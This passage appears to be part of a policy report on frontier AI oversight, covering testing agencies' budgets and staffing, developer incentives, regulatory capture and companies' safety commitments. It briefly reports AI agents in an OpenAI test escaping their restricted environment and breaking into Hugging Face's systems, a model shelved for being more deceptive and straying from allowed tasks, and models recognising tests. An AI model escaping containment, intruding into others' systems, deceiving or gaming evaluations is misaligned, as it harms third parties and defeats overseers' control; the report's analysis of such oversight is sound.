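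Computing power may now be the larger difference. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Suppose CAISI spent its entire budget at that rate:

- $15,000,000 ÷ $2,400 = 6,250 researcher-days
- 6,250 ÷ 250 working days = 25 researchers for a year

CAISI could therefore give 25 researchers as much AI as OpenAI gives its median researcher, but it would have nothing left for their salaries. IFP puts the full cost of a technical post at CAISI, including overheads, at about $350,000 a year. With $600,000 of AI added, each researcher would cost about $950,000 a year, and CAISI could afford 15.

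The larger bodies would also struggle. UK AISI would need $54 million a year to equip its 90 technical staff in this way, which is more than half of its apparent budget. The EU would need $24 million for a safety unit of 40.

These sums overstate the gap in one respect, because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models and so its real cost is lower. That is itself an advantage, since a government has to pay the list price or ask for a discount. The sums understate the gap in another respect, because the $2,400 is for researchers' use of AI and presumably leaves out the much larger cost of training new models.

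A more serious objection is that testers need less computing power than OpenAI researchers, because they check models that somebody else has already paid to build. IFP expects CAISI to reuse its tests for years, share the cost of chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other agencies, and leave most measurement of general ability to industry, which already does it well. Its $84 million plan therefore includes only about $5 million to $6 million for computing. On IFP's assumptions, the plan would pay for roughly 180 staff, so each would have about $120 of computing per working day, a twentieth of the OpenAI figure.

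That looks too low, partly for reasons IFP itself gives. A model's performance depends increasingly on the software and tools around it, so testers have to try many set-ups to find the most it can do. They then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or exploited a flaw in the question. The expectation that a test will last for years also seems doubtful, because some models recognise tests. If testers have to keep building new and more realistic ones, both the work and its cost begin to resemble those of the developer's research.

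CAISI doesn't need to match OpenAI's resources. But on its current budget it has to choose between hiring people and giving them enough computing power, and an agency with five times the money would still face that choice, though less severely.

### Lawyers and engineers

The complaint that AI agencies have more lawyers than capability is mostly wrong about who works at the bodies that test frontier models, though what those bodies can do is a separate question. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the EU's safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The AI Office began recruiting technology specialists in March 2024 and didn't advertise for legal and policy officers until that December. Even the compliance unit, where you would expect mostly lawyers, has advertised a post in information technology (European Commission, 2025).

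UK AISI has a smaller share of technical staff than the safety unit in Brussels. In August 2025, about 90 of its 250 staff, or 36%, were technical. The other 160 are unlikely to have been mostly lawyers, because UK AISI has no law to enforce. A testing body also needs people to run projects, deal with companies and brief ministers.

It is harder to tell whether most of the EU's 2026 recruits will be technical, because the Commission hasn't announced how it will divide about 40 jobs among four profiles: technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Only the first profile is technical, though it covers ten kinds of expert, including people who try to break a model's safeguards, specialists in AI chips, and forecasters. The compliance unit was also advertising separately that summer for a legal officer (European Commission (2026)) and an administrative assistant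 (European Commission's *Administrative Assistant* (2026)), but two vacancies are too few to show the balance between technical and other staff in a unit of more than 30.

A regulator needs lawyers to write requests for information that companies can't easily sidestep. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office would also need a case that could survive in court if it threatened to impose the maximum fine. That fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which Christoph calculates would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company.

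The claim about capability is stronger. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that three advocacy groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, with support from two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for instance by checking how much computation a company used or whether its test results are reliable. The safety unit has the right kind of people for this work, but only about 40 of them to cover all the frontier developers that sell in Europe.

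### Why the UK hired faster

UK AISI and the EU AI Office both compete for staff with companies that pay several times as much, but UK AISI grew much faster. It started in 2023 and had over 150 staff by December 2024, by Voss's count, and about 250 in August 2025. The AI Office started in 2024 and had about 85 staff and then more than 125 around the same two dates, and most of them were not working on frontier models.

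Money was part of the reason, as the starting budgets suggest. The British government also freed the institute from many of the usual civil service procedures. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that this let it behave like "great startups within government." The institute can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It also set out to recruit from the companies it would test. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the British and American institutes made experience at frontier developers one of their hiring targets. Within three months of its founding, the UK institute had hired people with more than 50 years of such experience combined. Later recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, who is now the institute's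 chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

The European Commission's hiring process made it harder to recruit staff. Applicants for the 2026 posts must be EU citizens with a working knowledge of two EU languages. They register in a central database, fill in a separate form, pass a multiple-choice test and attend an interview. Successful applicants get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. In 2025 Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that the process took so long that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface added that few European citizens have the skills, and that many of those who do have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

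Transformer also reported pressure to balance staff among the EU's 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule required this and described it as an implicit political wish. The Commission's 2026 notice for legal officers supports his view. In it, the Commission encourages applications from 14 under-represented countries but reserves no posts for them and promises to choose on merit.

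The delays left the office without a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser after its first 100 days. Both posts were still empty in autumn 2025, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as adviser, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office did attract some strong people, including one from Google and one from UK AISI, but at least two of its staff left in 2025.

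The six-year limit is a particular problem for this office because the obvious alternative employer for its specialists is a developer. After six years, a specialist on one of these contracts has learned how to question a developer, but the Commission can keep that person only by finding them another kind of post.

Uuk suggested that the difference also exists because UK AISI's staff can concentrate on advanced models and don't work inside a regulatory system, whereas the AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities. If researchers prefer research to enforcement, giving government testers legal powers may make them harder to recruit.

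CAISI has attracted experts despite low pay and a small budget. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. This small group tests American frontier models under voluntary agreements, evaluates foreign ones and does its own research. But CAISI can easily lose such people. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Anyone thinking of leaving a developer for CAISI now has to consider whether their former employer's politics could get them removed.

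### What the testers found

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes its abilities and the tests it went through. Transformer compared the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. In them, both companies list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but credit none to CAISI.

This is good evidence that people in government can understand frontier models well enough to do useful technical work on them, contrary to the strong sceptical view. The companies had every opportunity to find the flaws first and no obvious reason to flatter a government institute.

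It is weaker evidence that CAISI's work is poor. Developers choose what to include in a system card, and they may have left out findings that CAISI gave them. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, so outsiders can't check. CAISI did test Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline, though the results seem to have had little influence on that decision. UK AISI also has almost six times as much money as CAISI, so it ought to find more.

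The EU AI Office has no comparable record of findings because it gained the right to demand access only in August. So far, its visible work has been asking questions. Besides the August requests, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had, which ones affected the EU and what they changed afterwards. The office therefore has the shortest testing record despite having the strongest legal powers, and the institute with the best testing record depends on companies' consent.

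### Borrowed experts and computing

All three bodies borrow some of the resources they lack. The EU has the most formal arrangement, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed for two-year terms. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) lists their backgrounds, which include frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing. The panel advises on how to evaluate models and which ones pose systemic risks. It can also formally alert the AI Office to a risk, which gives the office grounds to evaluate a model, and panel members can carry out the evaluation.

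On paper this more than doubles the number of experts available to the safety unit, but the new experts are advisers, not staff. Christoph warns that few independent people anywhere are qualified to evaluate frontier models. The office will often compete for them with developers and other governments.

American agencies can lend staff to CAISI, and a federal scheme lets universities and other outside bodies send staff on temporary assignments. IFP regards these as stopgaps that wouldn't sustain even a basic service. It supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could help pay for CAISI's work. The foundation would bring in money faster than Congress is likely to, but some of it could come from the companies whose models CAISI tests.

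In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page report on the incident. Kevin Frazier told Broadband Breakfast that the groups worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and with $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI's median researcher would use that much computing in about 167 working days. Frazier said basic questions remained open, including how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems.

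OpenAI decided how much computing the investigators had and which files they saw, so it could limit the inquiry without influencing what they wrote. The credits don't show that the investigators went easy on OpenAI. A developer could similarly limit a government tester that relies on its credits. A regulator that relies on the industry for its experts may also come to share the industry's outlook, though that is more a problem of incentives than of resources.

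Outside researchers also used to help at no cost. David Krueger told the Canadian committee (openparliament.ca transcript) that until about five years ago AI companies published most of their research, so academics understood how the most advanced systems worked and could check them more effectively. Companies now release much less. Krueger wants independent experts to see how developers train their models, see what data they use, and test the finished product. He also wants to start holding companies to account before governments catch up on talent.

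## What companies and governments are rewarded for

A developer that knows its model is dangerous and has the staff to make it safer may still release it unchanged, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. For the same reason, the company will tend to spend too little on safety even if its employees are careful and well informed. But officials have their own reasons to act against the public interest, so government intervention may make matters worse.

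### Why a well-informed company may take too much risk

The chemical company DuPont emitted PFOA, a toxic industrial chemical, for six decades. Shapira and Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, studied internal documents and concluded that polluting was a rational decision for DuPont given the likely chance of detection, even though prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. DuPont faced close to $1 billion in penalties, but most of that fell due in 2017, more than thirty years after the decisions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?* (2017).

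In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), Shapira and Zingales ask why lawsuits, regulation and reputation all failed to deter DuPont. One reason, which they had already given in 2017, is that DuPont controlled most of the information. Victims can't sue over harm they can't trace, and regulators can't punish conduct they don't know about. The information gap therefore gives the company less reason to be careful, as well as weakening the regulator's judgment.

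Some AI disasters would come to light much faster. If a model shut down a power grid, investigators would start work that day. It could be far harder to show that a particular model had helped someone grow a pathogen.

A company also can't lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $500 billion of harm, other people bear the remaining $400 billion. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured how companies respond to similar protection. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up the toxic sites of insolvent subsidiaries. Akey and Appel's comparison group was regions where courts already followed a narrow rule, because the decision changed much less there.

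Where parent companies gained protection from liability, their subsidiaries' plants increased toxic ground emissions by 5–9% over the next five years, relative to the comparison group. The plants also made 15–17% fewer production changes meant to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, which suggests that the plants polluted more because they did less to prevent it. Most of the increase came from the subsidiaries least able to pay for a clean-up. The effect is modest, and chemical plants differ from AI laboratories, but this is good evidence that managers take into account who will pay for the damage.

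Competition adds to the pressure. If two developers are about to release similar models and one spends another three months on testing, it will lose some customers to its rival. Society loses much less than the careful company does, because those customers still get a model. If the rival tested less, the delay may not even keep a dangerous model off the market. Requiring both companies to run the tests removes most of this disadvantage, since neither can win customers by skipping them. The pressure is also weaker if customers switch easily, because a company that releases late can then win them back.

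No national rule can do the same for a race between countries. Abiri argues that countries which drop their safeguards to win such a race create dangers that all sides share. This argument is convincing for accidents and for pathogens, which don't stop at borders, but less so for conventional military strength, where a country that slowed down alone might fall behind.

### What pushes companies towards caution

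Winter and Bullock find some merit in the argument that markets reward safety, because a catastrophe would damage a developer's reputation and invite a regulatory backlash. Evidence from pollution suggests that reputation matters less than one might expect. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the market value companies lost after environmental violations with their legal penalties. The amounts were about the same, so investors apparently expected little loss of business beyond the penalties. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed this result and found the same in newer data.

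A likely explanation is that the victims of pollution usually aren't the polluter's customers. Someone who loses files to a faulty AI agent can cancel their subscription, but most victims of a disease engineered with AI would not be the developer's customers. These studies mainly concern ordinary violations, though, and a catastrophe that investigators traced to one developer could well destroy that company.

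Even customers who would benefit from safety don't always pay for it. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge. Three years later, when the industry still believed that "safety doesn't sell", a Swedish carmaker let its competitors use its three-point belt. Seat belts protect the customer, whereas an AI model that won't help terrorists mostly protects other people, so its safety is presumably harder to sell. Business customers may still pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, and some of the work to prevent those failures will also reduce the larger dangers.

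Staff may have more influence than customers, because developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But staff who own shares profit from an early release. And when the most worried employees leave, the company loses the people most likely to object next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a reply to Tabarrok that he left partly because he had lost faith in the policies then under discussion, which he thought the largest companies would probably escape.

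Liability has the firmest evidence. The pollution studies found that legal penalties accounted for nearly all of what violators lost, and Akey and Appel found that companies took less care when the law exposed them to less liability. Liability also uses the developer's knowledge, because a company that expects to pay for harm decides for itself which precautions are worthwhile. It works badly when the harm costs more than the company can pay.

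### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. Its developer could lose at most $100 billion, and $4 billion of safety work would halve the chance of that harm.

- Without the work, the expected harm is 2% of $500 billion, or $10 billion. The company's expected loss is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion.
- With the work, both figures halve, to $5 billion and $1 billion.
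- The work is therefore worth $5 billion to society and $1 billion to the company. It costs $4 billion, so the company declines.

The company understands the risk perfectly and still makes a choice that costs society a net $1 billion. A race would widen the gap between the company's interests and society's. If the work also sent $2 billion of profit to a rival, it would cost the company $6 billion but still cost society only about $4 billion.

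A government that could identify a dangerous model should order the work. Now suppose only half of new models are dangerous and the rest carry no risk. The work gains society $1 billion on each dangerous model and wastes $4 billion on each safe one.

| What the regulator does | Average result per dangerous model | Average result per safe model | Average over all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
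| Orders the work for every model | +$1 billion | −$4 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| Uses a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones | +$0.9 billion | −$0.4 billion | +$0.25 billion |
| Uses a perfect test | +$1 billion | $0 | +$0.5 billion |

The company's incentives are equally bad in every row. They justify intervention, but whether it helps depends on what the regulator knows. An ignorant regulator does more harm here than the badly motivated company. A regulator with a good but imperfect test achieves half the benefit it would with perfect knowledge.

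That result is fragile. The gain would vanish if dangerous models learned to recognise the test and it caught only 40% of them, or if the test cost $250 million per model to run, though that is more than sixteen times CAISI's budget for 2026.

A regulator needs less information when the safety work it requires is cheap. If the work cost $2 billion instead of $4 billion, the company would still refuse to do it, because it would gain only $1 billion from it. But requiring the work for every model would now leave society $0.5 billion better off per model, even without a test.

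*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, by the law scholar Steven Shavell (1983), sets out the general form of this problem. In the model, a company spends x on care and has an accident with probability p(x), which causes harm h. Society does best when the company minimises x + p(x)h. A company that faces only lawsuits instead minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where q is the probability that victims sue, y is the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The company takes too little care if it can't pay for the full harm or might not be sued.

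In the worked example, the company is certain to be sued, the harm is $500 billion and the company has $100 billion to lose. It would volunteer for the $4 billion of work only if it had at least $400 billion to lose. Even a company that could pay the full $500 billion would refuse if it expected to have more than a 20% chance of avoiding a suit.

In Shavell's model, the regulator can't observe the harm h that each company could cause, so the best it can do is set a single standard of care suited to the average harm. Companies with below-average risks then spend too much on care, and those with above-average risks spend too little. Regulation works better than liability when companies can't pay for the harm they cause, are unlikely to be sued, or pose similar risks; otherwise, liability works better.

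Shavell found that it is often best to use both liability and regulation. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need by itself, because the fear of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to exceed it. This advantage disappears if the threat of lawsuits is too weak to push any company beyond the standard. Shavell also found that regulation can correct the mistake when companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands better, for instance because only the government knows how poorly hospitals would cope with an epidemic. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) adds administrative costs to the factors that should decide between liability and regulation.

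Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures can't gather the detailed, changing information they would need to write good AI rules, and that courts can instead apply the existing law of negligence, fraud and contract. Shavell's analysis supports relying on courts for harms that a company can pay for and that victims can trace, which probably include most of the harms from AI. The case for relying on courts is weakest for the catastrophes that worry advocates of frontier regulation.

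### What officials are rewarded for

Suppose an official must decide whether to order the safety work in the example. If the official orders it for a safe model, the company wastes $4 billion and hardly anyone outside it notices. If the official lets a dangerous model through and disaster follows, there will be hearings and resignations. Ordering the work for every model is safest for the official's career, but that policy loses $1.5 billion each time.

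Delaying AI could do great harm that is hard to see. Matthew Barnett, who also replied to Tabarrok, pointed out that about 0.7% of people die each year. He used this as a rough measure of the harm a one-year pause would do to people now alive, assuming advanced AI could have saved those who died. Kokotajlo agreed that the benefit of a pause would have to exceed this figure, but thought a pause at the right moment would raise the chance of a good outcome by far more. Both estimates are guesses. Even if the harm is large, an official is unlikely to lose a job because an AI rule made a medicine arrive a year late.

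Blame encourages caution about harms that voters recognise, which may not be the most serious ones. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* contains a short story in which a company's safety researcher fears that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored. Her manager tells her to fix its poor recognition of people with facial tattoos instead, because an outdated rule makes that a condition of release. This could plausibly happen, because a mandatory task takes time from the small group of people who would otherwise look for unfamiliar dangers.

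Organised interests also shape rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A few companies with a great deal at stake will lobby hard, while most people have too little at stake individually to do the same. Large developers could use this advantage to block rules or, as David Sacks warned, to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Vice President JD Vance voiced a similar suspicion in February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By May 2026, a new frontier model had led the Trump administration to reconsider its dismissive view of AI safety.

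The more a rule costs to obey, the more it protects large companies from smaller competitors. Requiring a licence for every large training run could eliminate smaller developers and anyone who gives models away. *Ninety-five theses on AI* argues that a duty to test and disclose is different if it applies only to training runs costing more than $100 million, because compliance costs little compared with the computing. That seems right as long as the duty stays simple.

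Officials may also favour companies that could hire them later. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* reports mixed evidence on this "revolving door". Some studies found that companies prefer to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, which would reward competence over leniency. Others found that commissioners who later worked in the industry became more supportive of it in their final year in office. The second finding is a concern for the EU AI Office because it limits contracts to six years.

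Officials who rely on developers for expert advice may also gradually adopt their view, even if they don't want a job or a donation. Von Knebel describes a narrower danger, "information capture", in which companies overwhelm an agency with material or show it only a favourable selection. The EU's early expert group on AI ethics had four ethicists among its 52 members. The group removed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens from its guidelines, and industry representatives called the result a "positive vision".

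Party politics can also affect enforcement. Some observers suspected the US government of acting against Anthropic in 2026 partly out of political hostility. There is better evidence for a less dramatic effect in mining. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer analysed how the US Mine Safety and Health Administration responded to accidents, and found that political appointees measurably affected enforcement, beyond the industry's own influence. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to Moss and Carpenter's book on regulatory capture, reports this result. An AI agency could likewise become stricter or more lenient after an election, without any change in the models or bargain with the companies.

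### How often studies have shown capture

People allege regulatory capture much more often than they prove it. In a 2006 review, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó described evidence on its causes and consequences as "scarce", and Moss and Carpenter thought in 2014 that this was still broadly correct. Many older studies measured who gained from a rule and inferred that the winners had arranged it. In 1987, for example, Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that American workplace-safety and environmental rules burdened small firms and Southern industries most. They concluded that other firms were using regulation to harm competitors.

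That inference is too easy. Nearly every rule leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly, as an industry repeatedly and deliberately turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To establish it, they want a researcher to:

1. Say what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could contradict.
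2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Several celebrated cases look weaker by this standard. The table summarises four that Carpenter and Moss and their contributors examined.

| US agency | Why people suspected capture | What the closer look found |
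|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Commission (railways) | In 1892 a corporate lawyer told a railway president that the commission could be made useful to the railways | The letter is a prediction, and doesn't show what the commission did |
| Federal Radio Commission | In 1927 it refused to widen the broadcast band, which protected existing stations | No evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters; listeners and manufacturers also supported the decision |
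| Minerals Management Service (offshore drilling) | Its staff socialised with oil managers, and it missed the risk of the 2010 Gulf oil spill | Industry influence was real, but voters and legislators also pushed it towards the industry and gave it conflicting aims |
| Civil Aeronautics Board (airlines) | A Justice Department official told the Senate in 1975 that such agencies generally favoured the companies they regulated | Probably the nearest to a proven case, though the evidence that airlines' actions caused the policy is incomplete |

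Carpenter and Moss therefore offer no American case that fully meets their standard, and only one that comes close. This doesn't show that capture is rare, because they acknowledge that their insistence on intent may lead them to miss cases, and an official who sincerely adopts the industry's outlook leaves no record of a deal. Engstrom (2013) sees a problem with the first requirement, because people can present almost any policy as serving the public interest. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that complete capture is hard to find and partial influence is probably common.

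A rule may still be worth having even if the industry has partly influenced it. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" if the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and "strong" if it isn't. In simplified terms, capture is weak when the rule's benefits are greater than its costs plus whatever the industry's influence takes away.

In the worked example, the regulator with the imperfect test gains $0.25 billion per model. Suppose lobbyists persuade it to excuse half of the dangerous models it catches, while companies still do needless work on the safe models it flags by mistake. The gain falls to $0.025 billion per model, so capture is still weak, but barely. An agency that starts with little information has a small gain, and it doesn't take much lobbying to eliminate it.

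Frontier AI has some of the features that make industry influence over regulators likely, especially a handful of rich companies and a technology that outsiders find hard to understand. But Nolan McCarty, another contributor to the book, shows why a decision that favors the industry is poor evidence of such influence in such a field. A regulator that honestly pursues the public interest may still have to rely on the industry's information, and its decisions will then tend to suit the industry. The public may still be better off than with a ban or no regulation. On this view, the remedy is to give the agency other sources of expertise. Moss and Carpenter discuss independent experts and officials whose job is to argue against the agency's preferred decision.

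### Tabarrok's argument and the replies

Tabarrok uses these doubts about government to argue against AI regulation. He distinguishes misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which AI systems act against human interests on their own. He expects governments to neglect the risk of a global catastrophe, as he thinks they have neglected public debt and climate change. He expects them to prioritise military advantage and the interests of organised groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions.

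His main historical parallel is nuclear technology. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated, while they raced to build nuclear weapons. He fears that AI rules would similarly slow useful applications and leave governments free to pursue autonomous weapons, propaganda and predictive policing.

He also thinks campaigners can't control what politicians do with their warnings. When Sam Altman testified to the US Congress in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

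David Mathers replied that a state can leave OpenAI alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so blocking a safety law does nothing to prevent an arms race. Mathers added that companies do much of the basic research, so rules that slow them down would slow military AI as well. This is a strong answer to the claim that regulation causes militarisation, but the military share of AI could still grow, because a government can exempt its own projects from the rules.

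Another commenter, tlevin, accepted many of the obstacles but argued that Tabarrok had shown only that governments will regulate AI badly by default, not that a particular proposal would do more harm than good. Tlevin added that if safety advocates didn't lobby, other people would still lobby for bad rules. Mjreard argued that Germany's support for solar research in the early 2000s helped the climate even though much of the country's energy policy was poor, and that people could back the research without endorsing the rest. Tabarrok called that fair but maintained that fear of AI, once aroused, can help pass many other bad policies.

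People disagree partly about whether officials can take catastrophic risk seriously. California and New York now require large developers to assess the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, although Tabarrok had predicted that no government would even consider regulating misalignment. Mathers cited Paul Christiano's appointment to the American testing body. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the UK institute, said that it was studying both misuse and misalignment and that some people in government were "quite good, actually", though he called the situation contingent and precious. The White House's removal of Collin Burns from CAISI in 2026 suggests he was right that the situation could easily change.

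Tabarrok defends companies by appealing to asset prices. He argued that a farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has no similar asset to protect. A commenter called cousin_it objected that this would imply every departing politician obeys the highest bidder. The analogy is also weak because the price of a farm reflects damage to its own soil but not harm to a neighbour downstream, unless the law makes the farmer pay for it. Similarly, asset prices give an AI developer good reason to protect its future profits, but much less reason to prevent harm to outsiders that exceeds everything it owns.

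Kokotajlo granted that regulation often misfires and said he had considered regulatory capture the most likely outcome. He supported some rules anyway because he thought an unregulated race would be worse, and compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted that reasoning because people who believe everything is lost may support drastic measures, which could themselves cause a catastrophe if those people are wrong about the danger. Ngo was especially worried about totalitarianism and about governments proving worse than companies at aligning AI.

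Some people favour a pause because they doubt governments' competence. A reader of *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* agreed with Cochrane, an economist, that detailed rules would probably work badly, and preferred an international pause because officials would need less technical skill to run it. Kokotajlo thought a pause would also be harder for companies to capture than a more complicated rule. But like the order in the worked example that applies to every model, a pause would delay safe models as much as dangerous ones, because it involves no test to tell them apart.

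Kokotajlo's minimum proposal was much less demanding. He wanted developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, and to publish the goals and limits each system is supposed to have and their reasons for believing it has them. Everyone could then at least see if a company's only argument was that its usual training probably works. An agency could require this of every frontier developer without first knowing which models are dangerous, but it would still need a way to check whether the reports were true.

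## How AI companies have kept their own safety promises

Frontier AI developers have made public safety promises since 2023, and for most of that time almost no laws required companies to keep them. The developers' conduct is the best available evidence on self-regulation, but it is incomplete because outsiders know only what companies published, what staff told reporters and what others happened to notice.

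### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on much the same issues came into force, but there were no penalties for breaking them.

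*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments down into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on it. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a zero means a company gave no public evidence of keeping the promise. It may still have guarded its model weights well, and it has some reason to keep its defences secret. But a promise that outsiders can't check gives the public little assurance. A high score also gives little assurance. OpenAI scored highest in 2025, and a year later its agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems.

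The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received grades in the D range. None of the eight got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. The grades depend on the panel's judgment, and the institute has a position in the debate, but its ranking of the leading American companies is similar to the disclosure study's.

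In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that much. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public several weeks before it published the model's safety documentation.

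### Rewriting the rules

Safety frameworks were supposed to be firmer than the White House commitments. Developers used them to state in advance which dangerous abilities they would test for and what they would do if they found any. All three leading developers have since revised their frameworks.

| Framework | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023: persuasion is one of four tracked dangers | April 2025: persuasion is no longer a tracked danger |
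| The same | December 2023: no exception for what rivals do | April 2025: OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023: Anthropic will pause training if its safety measures fall behind its models' abilities | February 2026: no general promise to pause alone, but regular public reports on risk |
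| The same | Before May 2025: the security standard for more dangerous models covers a wider range of insiders | May 2025: the standard excludes sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024: thresholds for biology, cyberattacks, autonomy and AI research | September 2025: adds harmful manipulation, and models that might resist their operators' control |

Google DeepMind's revision made its framework broader. Anthropic made the most important change in the other direction, because the promise to pause would have been the hardest part of its policy to keep. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. That may be true, since a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, but it was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

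AI companies should sometimes change their safety rules as they learn more about their models. A threshold that looked sensible in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and the developer will probably find this out first. To outsiders, a revision based on better knowledge looks much like one made for convenience, though the timing gives some indication. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but companies still decide what goes into them.

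### Models that companies held back

Developers have also shown restraint that no law required. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, many of them responsible for widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It kept a version of this arrangement when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply for access, while the public got Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

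Here Anthropic knew about a danger before any government could have, and acted on it. This is the best example so far for leaving safety to developers. It also shows how much depends on the company, which chose the recipients and the date. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be selective, since large organisations pay well and calling a model too dangerous for general release attracts attention. Its precautions didn't satisfy the US government, which forced it to withdraw its newest models for almost three weeks in June.

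OpenAI's clearest act of restraint came in September, when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

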